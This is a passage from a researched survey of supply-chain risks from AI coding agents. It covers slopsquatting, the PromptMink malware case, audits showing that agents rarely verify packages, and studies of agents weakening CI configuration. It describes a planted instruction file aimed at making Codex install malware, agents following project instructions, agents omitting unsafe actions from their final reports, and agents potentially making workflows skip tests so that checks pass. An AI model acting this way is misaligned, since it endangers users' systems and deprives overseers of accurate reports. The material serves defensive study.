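The sources also disagree about the harm. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, says that the code was built to steal access keys and that anyone who installed it should treat the computer as fully compromised. Misal and Raj found that the code collected email addresses and details of the machine and its build system, but apparently no passwords or keys. The code's author told them in March 2026 that it was meant to show organizations that they were vulnerable.

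Misal and Raj still had good reasons to classify the packages as malware. The code collected far more data than a demonstration needed, nothing in the packages mentioned research, and the packages' author kept switching accounts. The packages also downloaded their harmful code from the author's server, so the author could change it without publishing a new version. The copies that researchers examined may therefore differ from what some earlier users received.

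npm 12's defaults now block this particular route, because PhantomRaven depended on remote web addresses and install scripts.

### Packages written to appeal to agents?

PromptMink is the clearest documented case of a coding agent helping to add a malicious package to a real project, but the package name was not hallucinated. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), from the security company ReversingLabs, describes more than 300 releases of 60 packages over seven months and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The packages stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet credentials.

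The attackers used two layers of packages. Packages in the first layer offered useful cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but they depended on second-layer packages that did. When npm removed a second-layer package, the attackers switched the first layer to a replacement, so the first-layer packages could stay on npm for months and build up a reputation.

On February 28, 2026, a commit (a recorded change) added the first-layer package `@solana-launchpad/sdk` to openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trader apparently written for a programming contest. The commit record names Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The package brought in `@validate-sdk/v2`, which contained the malicious code. Pezo writes that this gave the attackers access to users' wallets, but reports no specific theft.

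The record shows that the agent worked on the change, but not who chose the package. The developer might have asked for it by name, or the agent might have found it while looking for a function it needed. In an earlier case from January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that it had used the same package to create a cryptocurrency because the package had a function it needed. That account fits Pezo's theory better, although it is only the bot's own description.

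Pezo's theory is that the attackers wrote the packages' documentation to appeal to coding agents. The evidence is the large number of packages, their boastful descriptions, and these two cases. The report says only that agents "might have been" the real targets in one place, but elsewhere it says the packages fooled agents more successfully than people. Two cases can't support that comparison, especially without a count of human victims. Detailed documentation that matches a developer's needs would also attract people.

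Several of the defences described earlier would have failed here. The first-layer package had been public for about five months, so a cooldown would not have blocked it. Skipping install scripts would not have helped either, because the malicious code ran when a program used the package. A reviewer reading the manifest would have seen only the harmless-looking first layer, since the second appears in the lockfile.

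### How often do outsiders register invented names?

Churilov's paper gives the only broad count, which was made possible by an accidental disclosure. On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI and the security company Socket the list of names that all five models invented. The next day, Churilov mistakenly published the list in a public repository, where it stayed until November. Most of the other invented names had never been public, so Churilov could compare the two groups to see whether publication had led to more registrations.

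Of 2,282 hallucinated names, 25 (1.1%) had an owner after about six months. One was among the 104 names on the published list, and 24 were among the other 2,178, so the rates were almost the same.

Names that all five models invent may attract more registrations even if nobody publishes them, so Churilov's main test compared the published names with a closer group, names that exactly four models had invented. Churilov matched the two groups by name length and by how often the models produced the names. Outsiders had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 comparison names.

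These numbers are too small to show a moderate effect. If about 1% of names are registered within six months even without publication, roughly one of the 87 names would be. If publication doubled that rate to 2%, there would still be about a 17% chance of seeing no registrations, and if it tripled the rate, about a 7% chance.

Churilov calculates that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5% after publication, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller increase. The 95% interval for the measured difference in rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower to 2.5 points higher. An increase of 2.5 points would more than triple a rate of 1%, so the result is evidence against a rush to register the published names, but not against a smaller effect.

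The list was also rather obscure. People downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and one other user copied the repository. A list that appeared in the news could have a different effect.

The motives behind most of the 25 registrations are unknown. One was an npm package that the registry removed as malware. Another was an empty placeholder whose owner described it as a reservation, and a third, whose name had appeared in an earlier version of the paper, was also empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may be harmless projects whose names happen to match those the models made up, and researchers or defenders may have reserved others. Between 1 and 23 of the 25 registrations could therefore be malicious.

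Churilov also found at least 23 other names that the models suggest and that had carried malware before. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with placeholders, and ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, but Socket judged that outsiders could not exploit an npm placeholder, so the 13 seem safe for now. The original attackers may have picked names that people confuse with real packages, and the models may then have made the same mistake, so the earlier malware does not show that attackers took the names from models.

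### Is slopsquatting mostly a potential threat?

A complete slopsquatting attack requires a model to invent a package name, an attacker to register malware under that name, and somebody to install the package because of a model's output. In each documented case, at least one of these steps is missing or unproven.

| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Was there malware? | Did AI lead to an installation? |
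|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes, repeatedly | No | Probably in some cases, but people could make the same mistake |
| `react-codeshift` | Almost certainly | No | Probably, a few times a day |
| `unused-imports` | Plausible, but no published test | Yes, although its author called it research | Koi says so without showing a case |
| PromptMink | No | Yes | An agent co-authored one such change |
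| The removed npm package in Churilov's data | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The table supports the view that slopsquatting is still mostly a potential threat. Models have been inventing package names for years, and companies that sell protection against malicious packages have a strong incentive to publicize a complete attack, though an unnoticed one would not appear in the table. Attackers also have better options. The packages they altered in September 2025, such as chalk and debug, had billions of downloads a week, while `react-codeshift` had a few a day.

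Attackers can't register every invented name, either. Of the 16 npm names that all five models invent, Socket found that outsiders could register 12. The other four, all Ember names, account for 148 of the 209 mentions of the 16 names. The 12 available names came up 61 times in roughly 100,000 JavaScript answers, so an attacker who registered one of them could expect a mention about once in 20,000 such answers. PyPI's staff found that outsiders could register 41 of the names on Churilov's earlier list, or about a third.

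Attackers have even fewer opportunities in other languages. Lanyado found that many invented Go packages pointed to web addresses or accounts that already belonged to someone, and that many invented .NET names began with reserved prefixes such as Microsoft's. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports that, of the questions that produced an invented name, only 2.9% for Go and 21.2% for .NET led to a name an attacker could exploit.

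The opposing argument is that the attack costs so little that an attacker doesn't need many victims. Registration on npm and PyPI is free, neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, and Churilov estimated that all the model queries in the study cost about $1,160. The 88 Python names that all five models invented came up 2,490 times in total in about 100,000 answers. If a million people asked similar questions, an average name from that group would come up about 280 times. Nobody has measured how many of those mentions would lead to an installation, but if one in a hundred did, the attacker would gain two or three machines.

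An attacker who wants access to a particular company, or to one developer with publishing rights, doesn't need thousands of downloads. A few installations can be enough, and with a worm like Shai-Hulud, the damage from just one can spread far beyond the first victim.

Slopsquatting takes little effort, which convincingly explains why someone would try it. But if invented names were obviously profitable, attackers would probably have taken more than the 1% or so that Churilov observed over six months. Perhaps few attackers have tried, or perhaps most of these names attract too few installations to be worth even a small effort. For now, slopsquatting looks like a sideline for attackers who already publish malicious packages.

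That is still a reason to check unfamiliar packages, because the same check covers the other attacks. The attackers behind PromptMink, for example, published useful, well-described packages that a model could have chosen without hallucinating a name.

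## Do coding agents check a package before they install it?

Coding agents rarely check a package unless prompted. They opened a signature or similar evidence before installing in only 9 of Shan's 1,920 trials, and they never ran a command to verify it. Agents are much better at noticing a misspelled package name. But *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) gave agents projects that asked for versions with known flaws, and the agents installed those versions every time.

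### What an agent could check

An agent can check that the exact name belongs to the package the task needs and not to a lookalike. It can check the source, the registry or web address the package manager will download from. It can look up the publisher, the account that released the package, and see how long it has existed. It can also search an advisory database for known flaws or malware in the chosen version.

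Maintainers can publish further evidence with a release. A signature is a code computed from the release with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed that exact file. A build attestation is a build system's signed record of the source code and builder that produced the release. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the release's components so that users can look for advisories about each one.

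Passing these checks doesn't make a package safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised npm release that had a valid attestation but stole cloud credentials. A publisher's verified status can also be misleading. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, a tampered Claude Code add-on was available for about 11 hours under Anthropic's verified account in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. An Anthropic employee said the company had neither built nor published it. *Preflight* (2026) points out that evidence about a package's origin does not show how the package will behave inside a particular program.

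### Shan's audit

Shan tested whether agents look at such evidence when it is already in the project they are installing. Shan preregistered the audit's hypothesis, procedure and analysis plan.

The audit used nine versions of each of six open-source research projects, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing. One version was unmodified, four had one kind of evidence each (a signature, an attestation, an SBOM, or a file declaring the project's official channels), and another had all four kinds. Two had a signature or an attestation from the wrong issuer, as a forged or hijacked release would. The last reproduced contradictions in the project's own metadata, such as an ambiguous author.

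Three models had to install these projects. Half of the trials used a harness that asked for approval before each command. Shan later ran a smaller set of trials with three more capable models.

| Model | Trials | Opened evidence before installing | Ran a verification command |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
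| claude-fable-5 (added) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-5.6 (added) | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (added) | 72 | 1 | 0 |

The count of nine positive trials is generous, because in three of them Sonnet opened a file but then ran out of turns or produced unreadable output, so it never installed anything. Most of the nine involved the same project. Claude Fable 5 opened none of the evidence, but it had only 50 trials because the study reached its $100 spending limit. Each Fable 5 trial cost about $1, ten times as much as a Sonnet trial.

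No agent noticed the forged signatures, which came from the wrong issuer, because none tried to verify them. Agents opened the signature or key in 2 of 192 trials with a valid signature and in 1 of 192 with a forged one. For attestations, the corresponding counts were 4 of 192 and 0 of 192.

Requiring approval did not prompt agents to check either. They opened evidence in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and 6 of 960 without it. A script granted every request, so these trials don't show what a careful person would do with one.

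### Why the logs matter

Shan scored the trials from logs rather than from what the agents wrote. Each trial ran in its own container, an isolated environment that recorded which files the agent opened and which commands it ran. Opening the README did not count as looking at evidence. Neither did opening a signature after running the installation command, since it could no longer affect the decision to install.

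The agents' own reports were not a reliable guide to whether they had tried to install the software. In 998 of the 2,114 trials, the agent ran an installation command but reported that the software was not installed. Many of these reports were probably accurate, because the container had no network connection and so most of the commands failed. But someone reading only the summaries could have mistaken a failed installation for a decision not to install.

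### How far does the result carry over?

The overall rate of 0.5% understates how often the better models open evidence. The small Qwen model ran 1,200 of the 1,920 trials and finished in about two turns on average, too soon to explore the project. A fifth of all trials used the unmodified projects, where Shan had added no evidence. Sonnet opened evidence in about 3% of the trials where Shan had added some (8 of 252).

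The results for the more capable models are also less certain than they look. Shan tested these models only on the unmodified projects and on the version with all four kinds of evidence, so just 36 of GPT-5.6's trials contained any evidence to find. It opened nothing in those trials, but its true rate of opening something could still be nearly 10%.

No agent verified anything in any of the 2,114 trials, which makes this a stronger result. However, the agents had little reason to verify. The user had already chosen the project, and a copy was on the machine. The signature covered an archive of the source code, while the agent installed from the project folder, so a valid signature would have been weak evidence about the files it was about to use. An agent that adds a package from npm or PyPI has more reason to check, because it chooses the package itself and downloads code it hasn't seen.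 But it also has to find the evidence, so it may not check more often.

The container had no network connection, so agents could not look anything up in a registry or an advisory database. Shan therefore measured only whether agents read evidence in the project folder, not whether they make the more ordinary checks of names, sources and advisories.

Shan also used one fixed prompt, which did not ask for verification, so the result describes what agents do by default. An agent that never verifies a signature by default may still do it well when asked.

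There is often no evidence for an agent to check. Of 30 supercomputing and quantum computing projects that Shan had checked by hand in earlier work, two published signed releases, one had an attestation and none had a software bill of materials (SBOM). An agent that required a signature would have rejected 28 of the 30.

### Names, sources and versions

Bagmar and Saraf tested the more ordinary checks in July 2026. They ran nine combinations of four harnesses (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor) and seven models. In each of twelve scenarios, the agent got a routine request to set up a Python project whose files led to an unsafe package. They counted a run as a catch only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing.

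The table adds up the results of all nine combinations for the main kinds of problem.

| Problem | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong package name (four scenarios) | 989 of 1,080 (92%) |
| Untrusted source (three scenarios, one in two variants) | 127 of 360 (35%) |
| Known-vulnerable version (one scenario, ten packages) | 0 of 270 |

Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught the untrusted source in all 40 of its runs, while the other eight combinations together caught it in 27% of theirs. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models have read many security advisories about misspelled names, whereas companies use extra package sources every day for legitimate reasons. This explanation seems plausible, but they did not test it.

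Agents were least likely to follow instructions that came from an unexpected place. When a program's error message recommended a package, every combination declined to install it in every run. The same models were far more likely to follow instructions in a project's own files.

The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show that agents check less than people do. Developers also install packages without looking at the source, and few would search an advisory database before setting up someone else's project.

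### The versions that no agent refused

The zero for known-vulnerable versions needs context because the projects' own files specified these versions, and a developer who asks an agent to set up a project usually wants them. Refusing to install them would often be unhelpful. The ideal response might be to install the version and clearly report the flaw.

Opus 4.8 did this in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations never mentioned a flaw. Bagmar and Saraf count a late warning as a failure, which is right for malware that runs during installation. But a flaw like the one in the shop's image library usually does no harm until the program is in use, so a warning after installation still leaves time to change the version.

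The models could describe the flaws when asked directly. In a separate test, Bagmar and Saraf told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable packages in each of three ecosystems. With Python's pip and Rust's Cargo, which print no security warnings, neither model mentioned any flaw. npm prints known advisories after installing, and Opus passed the warning on in all 20 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in one. Printing an advisory is therefore not enough to warn users if the agent decides what they see.

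### An instruction file aimed at Codex

Agents follow a project's files largely because they are supposed to, and attackers have begun to exploit this. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file found on a customer's computer that was meant to make Codex install a malicious npm package. It was the kind of file developers use to give coding agents standing instructions. The company's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

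The only documented effect on a real user is one blocked installation. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of Forever Security's tests. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package, and the researchers ran the real one once, on an isolated virtual machine. They also tested Claude Code with a different file of instructions, which it followed about half the time. Those instructions targeted the user's login instead of installing a package, so the two rates can't be used to compare how careful the agents are about packages.

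*Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the package belonged to a campaign of eight npm packages with 40,000 downloads in total. That total doesn't show how many of the downloads came from instruction files. Also outside the laboratory, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that agents had installed suspicious code inside corporate networks.

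Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports no public response from either company as of November 2. Forever Security's argument excuses the companies too easily. Researchers had already identified the package as malware, so a harness that looked up every package before installing it could have blocked this one, whichever file requested it. The lookup would not have helped during the roughly two years when the campaign went unnoticed.

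### Should the model, the harness or the user check?

Leaving the checks to the model means relying on knowledge it often doesn't use. Bagmar and Saraf found that instructions help, but only with the problem they mention. Telling Codex's models to examine sources raised their catch rate in one untrusted-source scenario from 0% to 93%, but didn't raise it for a vulnerable version. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions raised its refusals of one vulnerable package from 2 in 10 runs to 10 in 10.

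Users can give these instructions only if they know which problems to list, and users who know that need the least help. Users can also ask for a review afterwards. In one test, Sonnet installed a package from an untrusted source in all ten runs, then identified the problem in all ten when the user asked for a quick security review. If the package had contained malware, the review would have come too late. A second agent could do the review automatically, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that a reviewer running the same model may miss the same problems.

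The harness is the best place for checks that have a definite answer. It receives each command before running it, so it can look up the package's name, source and advisories every time, regardless of what the model has read or whether the user remembered to ask. Shan, Bagmar and Saraf all recommend this. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* also places the check between the agent's proposal and the install command, and notes that existing controls don't reliably cover that step.

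Current harnesses affect whether a model catches a problem, but not in a consistent direction. With the same project and the same untrusted source, Opus 4.8 caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. In another scenario, Sonnet 4.6 caught the problem in no runs in Claude Code and in all ten in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to security advice in Copilot's standing instructions. The pause may not be the cause, because the products differ in other ways and Shan found no benefit from an approval step alone.

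A fixed check in the harness would make the outcome depend less on such differences. Bagmar and Saraf built such a check, a blocking hook that caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they designed it for, including the vulnerable versions that every model had installed. It missed the package that an error message recommended and that every model had refused. That package existed and had no known flaw, so the only problem was that the project did not need it.

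The model therefore still has to judge whether a project needs a package, and the user should decide what happens when a check fails for a legitimate reason, such as the package coming from a company's private registry. This division of work still leaves gaps. In the PromptMink case, a check of the useful first-layer package would have found little wrong.

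## Which configuration changes weaken security, and how often do agents make them?

A coding agent can also weaken a project's security just by editing a settings file. In a July 2026 study, 38.9% of agents' pull requests that touched sensitive files had at least one security smell, a pattern that often signals a weakness but doesn't prove one. Most of these smells were references to outside code by a label that the code's owner can move to different code, and nearly all human-written workflows contain such references too. Little is known about how often agents turn off existing protections.

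### Four kinds of weakening

In each of these examples, the new setting gets rid of an error or saves effort, and the software works as before.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate checking turned off | `strict-ssl=true` in npm's settings | `strict-ssl=false` |
| Permissions widened | `contents: read` in a CI workflow | `permissions: write-all` |
| Action named by a movable tag | An action's name followed by a 40-character commit ID | The same name followed by `@v4` |
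| Security check skipped | A failed check stops the release | `continue-on-error: true` lets the release go ahead |

When npm connects to a registry, the server presents a certificate to prove that it controls that web address, and npm stops with an error if the certificate is invalid. Developers often meet this error inside companies that inspect network traffic with their own certificates. Setting `strict-ssl` to false removes the error, but npm will then accept any server that intercepts the connection and poses as the registry. The lockfile still gives some protection to packages it already lists, because a substituted file would not match the recorded checksum. A package added while the checking is off has no earlier checksum, so npm would record the checksum of the file the impostor sent. Configuring npm to trust the company's certificate would fix the error without this risk.

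Permissions often grow in the same way. GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary token, and the workflow file can limit what the token allows. Suppose the shop's test workflow can only read the code, and an agent adds a step that posts the test results as a comment. GitHub rejects the comment, so the agent grants the workflow every permission, although permission to write comments would have been enough. The comment now appears, but a malicious dependency that obtains the token during a test run can also change the shop's code.

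A workflow refers to an action by its name and a version, which can be a commit ID or a tag. A commit ID is computed from the code and its history, so it always refers to the same code. A tag such as `v4` is a label that whoever controls the action's repository can move to different code. An agent therefore weakens a workflow if it replaces a commit ID with a tag, or adds a new action by tag to a workflow that otherwise uses commit IDs.

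Skipping a check is the most direct way to make a failing build pass. The shop's workflow might compare its dependencies with published advisories and stop the release when it finds a serious flaw. An agent told to fix the build could delete that step, or keep it and add `continue-on-error: true` so that the workflow continues after the check fails. A reviewer may overlook the second edit because the check still appears in the file.

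None of these settings is always wrong. For example, a workflow that publishes releases needs write permission, and a team may have good reason to drop a check that keeps raising false alarms. The list of four kinds is also incomplete. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) distinguishes ten common weaknesses in workflow files alone.

### How a movable tag exposed thousands of projects

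In March 2025, attackers took over `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a pull request has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attackers added a malicious commit and moved the action's existing tags to it. *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the affected tags as v1 through v45.0.7. Projects that used an old version tag therefore received the same malicious code as those that used a recent one.

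The projects' own files did not change, and their workflows still named the same action and tag, so there was no pull request to review. The next time a workflow ran, it fetched the new code. According to a copy of GitHub's advisory on Ecosyste.ms, a script read secrets from the memory of the program running the workflow and printed them in the log. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow logs unless the project restricts access.

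CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets that could leak. An attacker can use a stolen npm token to publish malicious releases, as the Shai-Hulud worm did, so a weak workflow can also harm everyone who depends on the project.

The tags pointed to the malicious code on March 14 and 15. Of the 23,000 repositories that used the action, only those that ran the workflow during those two days could have lost secrets. Projects that named the action by an earlier commit ID kept running the old code. A commit ID would not have protected a project that updated it to the malicious commit during the attack.

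*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that GitHub's guidance describes a full commit ID as the only way to use an action as an unchangeable release, and that organizations can require one by policy. GitHub has since added immutable releases, whose tags nobody can change after publication. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026) cites GitHub's August 2025 documentation of this feature, along with its advice to action developers to keep moving major-version tags such as `v4`. Immutable releases therefore don't remove the risk for workflows that use those tags.

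Like a pinned package version, a commit ID does not update automatically, so it suits a project that has a bot or a person to keep it up to date.

### What does the 38.9% count?

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) gives the most detailed count of risky configuration in agents' work. The researchers took pull requests from AIDev, the collection that Singla and colleagues also used, and kept only changes to files where mistakes are especially risky: CI workflows, infrastructure settings, shell scripts and files likely to contain secrets. This left 16,112 file changes in 4,022 pull requests. They used two language models to search the added lines for smells and counted anything that either model flagged.

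They found 8,701 smells, spread over 1,563 of the pull requests (38.9%).

| Category | What it covers | Smells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain integrity | Movable tags for actions and container images, tools installed without a fixed version | 7,160 | 82.3% |
| Excessive privilege | Containers running as root, files that any user can change, broad CI permissions | 835 | 9.6% |
| Secrets | Passwords, keys and tokens written into files | 294 | 3.4% |
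| Weak hardening | Debug modes, secrets in logs, disabled encryption | 163 | 1.9% |
| Open networks | Services reachable from any address, public-access settings | 153 | 1.8% |
| Insecure connections | Unencrypted addresses, disabled TLS (the encryption behind HTTPS), weak ciphers | 96 | 1.1% |

References that don't fix a version therefore dominate the total. Most smells in the supply-chain category are lines such as an action followed by `@v4`, and few involve malicious packages or known flaws. The flag rate reached 87.6% for CI files and Docker files, which describe containers. All the other categories together contain 1,541 smells, including the more serious ones. Secrets account for 99.6% of the smells that the models rated critical.

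The 38.9% is also a share of only those pull requests that touched high-risk files. Most agent pull requests touch no such file, so the rate among all agent pull requests would be much lower.

Sakib and colleagues checked the two models against 376 hand-labelled changes. About 91% of the models' flags were correct, and the models found about 78% of the smells. If those rates hold for the whole sample, the true number of smells is roughly 17% higher than the models' count. How much risk a smell poses is more uncertain, because a tag on one of GitHub's own actions is less worrying than a tag on a third party's.

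Because the study scanned only added lines, it can't always tell whether an agent weakened existing configuration. Referring to an action by tag is risky either way, but the added line looks the same whether it belongs to a new workflow or replaces a safer commit ID. The method would also miss the plainest form of the fourth kind of weakening, deleting a security check, because a deletion leaves no added line.

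### Do people write safer configuration?

Sakib and colleagues' abstract and conference poster give rates for five agents, from 34.9% for OpenAI's Codex to 45.5% for GitHub's Copilot, but none for pull requests by people. Other studies suggest that the rate for people would also be high. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows in Java, C++ and Python projects. Of these, 93.7% named at least one action by a tag, and only 6.3% (2.7% for Python) named any by a commit ID.

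*Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fewer than 3% of repositories follow the advice to use commit IDs, and a study in which 99.8% of workflows had more permissions than they needed because their projects had kept a default that allowed reading and writing. An agent that writes `@v4` and leaves the permissions unchanged therefore produces a workflow like nearly all of those in its training data. Sharma and colleagues found that the tag an agent writes is often old, too.

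A fair comparison would match agents' and people's pull requests from the same projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) did this for files that set up cloud servers. Across 2,645 matched pairs, it found smells in 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the people's. These were sustainability smells rather than security smells, so the result doesn't directly apply to security. But the smells depended on the task and repository, not on who wrote the change, and the same could be true of movable tags.

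*Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on writing files for Ansible, a tool that configures servers automatically. The files had to set up a web server or a database, and the researchers compared the results with the CIS benchmarks, which are published checklists of secure settings. Without security guidance, all 16 models produced code with security smells, and their code did worse than code by human developers.

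Adding the checklist and good Ansible practices to the prompt changed the ranking. The best model met 95% to 100% of the requirements, compared with 23% to 43% for the human code. Even with this help, only 4 of the 16 models produced compliant code. The developers who wrote the human code presumably did not have the checklist, so this comparison mostly shows the value of precise instructions. The models were also writing new files, which is easier to guide than a small edit to a project with its own conventions.

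### Who leaks the secrets?

People introduced 67.6%, or about 50, of the 74 real secrets that Sakib and colleagues found in agents' pull requests, and agents introduced the other 24. An agent's pull request can contain human commits because developers often add to the work before merging it. The models had flagged 294 possible secrets, but only these 74 were genuine credentials.

The study counts how many secrets people and agents added, but not how often each had the opportunity, so it doesn't show that people are more careless. For example, a person may need a real key to connect the new feature to a real service, while the agent has only a placeholder.

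Sakib and colleagues also report that automated and human review missed 81.1% of the genuine secrets before the code was merged. Automated tools flagged the other 14. It is less clear what happened to the 60 unflagged secrets. The researchers' poster labels them "silently removed", which suggests that somebody noticed at least some of them and took them out without comment. If so, "missed" is too strong for those cases. Even after a secret is removed from a file, it stays in the project's history until somebody rewrites that history, so the owner has to replace the credential.

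### How often do agents edit CI files?

Agents rarely change CI workflows. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) analysed the 33,596 agent pull requests from 2025 that Singla and colleagues also used. About 7% of them (2,383) changed a CI file, and CI files made up 1.1% of all file changes (7,817 of 711,923). The 3.25% that the paper's abstract gives for CI files covers all YAML files, a format also used for many other kinds of settings. Nearly all the CI changes (96.8%) were to GitHub Actions.

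Maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed CI files and 71.8% of those that didn't. This small gap may reflect the mix of agents more than caution about CI files. Codex wrote most of the pull requests, had the highest merge rate and edited YAML files least often, so it raises the merge rate for pull requests without CI changes. For two of the five agents, Copilot and Devin, maintainers were significantly more likely to merge a pull request if it changed a CI file.

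Ghaleb also compared 99,930 workflow runs. They succeeded 75.6% of the time when the pull request changed GitHub Actions files and 74.9% of the time when it didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code.

That conclusion is about whether the workflows run, and a passing build does not show that a workflow is secure. A workflow with a movable tag or excessive permissions succeeds as often as a strict one, and removing a check that would have failed raises the success rate. Ghaleb did not examine what the changes did, so there is no reason to think that agents often raised their success rates this way, but the rates would not show it if they did.

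### Do other people look at these changes?

The risk is greater if nobody else reads the new configuration. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines merged pull requests that changed an application's code and its infrastructure files together, using two collections of pull requests created in June and July 2025. These combined changes made up about 4.5% of agents' pull requests in both collections, and 3.3% of human pull requests in the one collection that included them. More than 70% of the agents' combined changes involved CI files.

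Soualhi and Suleiman paired combined changes with pull requests of similar size that changed only application code. In these pairs, 43.1% of the agents' combined changes in one collection and 56.2% in the other were merged without a comment or review from another person, compared with 19.0% of humans' combined changes. The 56.2% and 19.0% figures are rough because they come from only 80 and 79 pull requests. Half of the agents' unreviewed changes were merged within about 31 minutes.

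Adding infrastructure to a pull request had no consistent effect on review. It made agents' work more likely to be reviewed in the larger collection. In the smaller one, it apparently made review less likely, but that difference could be due to chance.

Agents' work also got less review when it came from contributors without permission to change the project directly. Other people reviewed 63.6% of agents' pull requests in this group and 82.7% of human ones, which makes the rate for agents about a quarter lower. After adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of a review (the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed pull requests) were 63.7% lower for agents. This comparison covers all kinds of pull requests, not only those with infrastructure changes.

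These figures probably overstate how many changes go unread. The study counts a change as unreviewed even if a maintainer read it and merged it without commenting, or if a developer checked their own agent's work. It also left out pull requests that maintainers rejected, some of them presumably after careful review.

Soualhi and Suleiman describe a further problem, which they call circular verification. Usually the workflow that tests a pull request is independent of it. But when an agent edits the workflow and the application in the same pull request, the edited workflow may be the one that tests the edited application. Suppose the shop's agent changes the payment code and makes the workflow skip the payment tests. GitHub then reports that all checks have passed, and a maintainer who relies on that report has no independent evidence that the payment code works. The researchers did not measure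 how often agents' edits made a workflow less strict.

### Workflows that run agents

Some CI workflows run a coding agent, for example to review each pull request or answer new issues. The workflow's settings determine how much damage the agent can do if a stranger's text misleads it. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched almost 197,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found 9,265 current workflows that run or set up an agent.

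Many workflows that run coding agents start when somebody opens an issue or writes a comment. Of these, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% state what the workflow's token may do. The rest rely on the repository's default permissions, which may be narrow or broad. Only 24% of the actions that run the agents are referenced by commit ID, though this is apparently better than earlier figures for workflows in general.

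The weakest result is that only 55% of the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target` restrict who can trigger them. This event can give a workflow access to the project's secrets even when the pull request comes from a stranger. Ogenrwot and colleagues describe their measure of these restrictions as exploratory, and it covers only what the workflow files declare.

The data don't identify who wrote these workflows, and people may have written many or all of them. The same is true of the coding agent settings that *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined in 2,660 public projects. In 9.8% of the projects, the settings started a tool server, a program that gives the agent extra abilities, from a package without a fixed version. Among projects that configured any tool server, the share was 24.5%. A new release of the package can then run on a developer's machine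 even if nobody edits the project.

A further 2.5% of projects approved a broad class of commands in advance, such as running any Python program. Kapner and colleagues found many of their projects through lists and marketplaces for agent tools, so ordinary projects may differ. They also looked only at the settings in the files, and an organization's rules may override a broad approval. Both studies describe the conditions agents work under, but neither shows agents making those conditions worse.

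### What agents do after an ordinary error

Agents may weaken a setting because it prevents them from finishing a task. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents react to everyday errors when no attacker is involved. The researchers gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file or analysing data from a web page, and then simulated an error, for example by making the page unavailable. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports.

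When the researchers ran the tasks without errors, they found only three unsafe behaviours of any severity in 406 successful runs, so the errors clearly made unsafe behaviour more likely.

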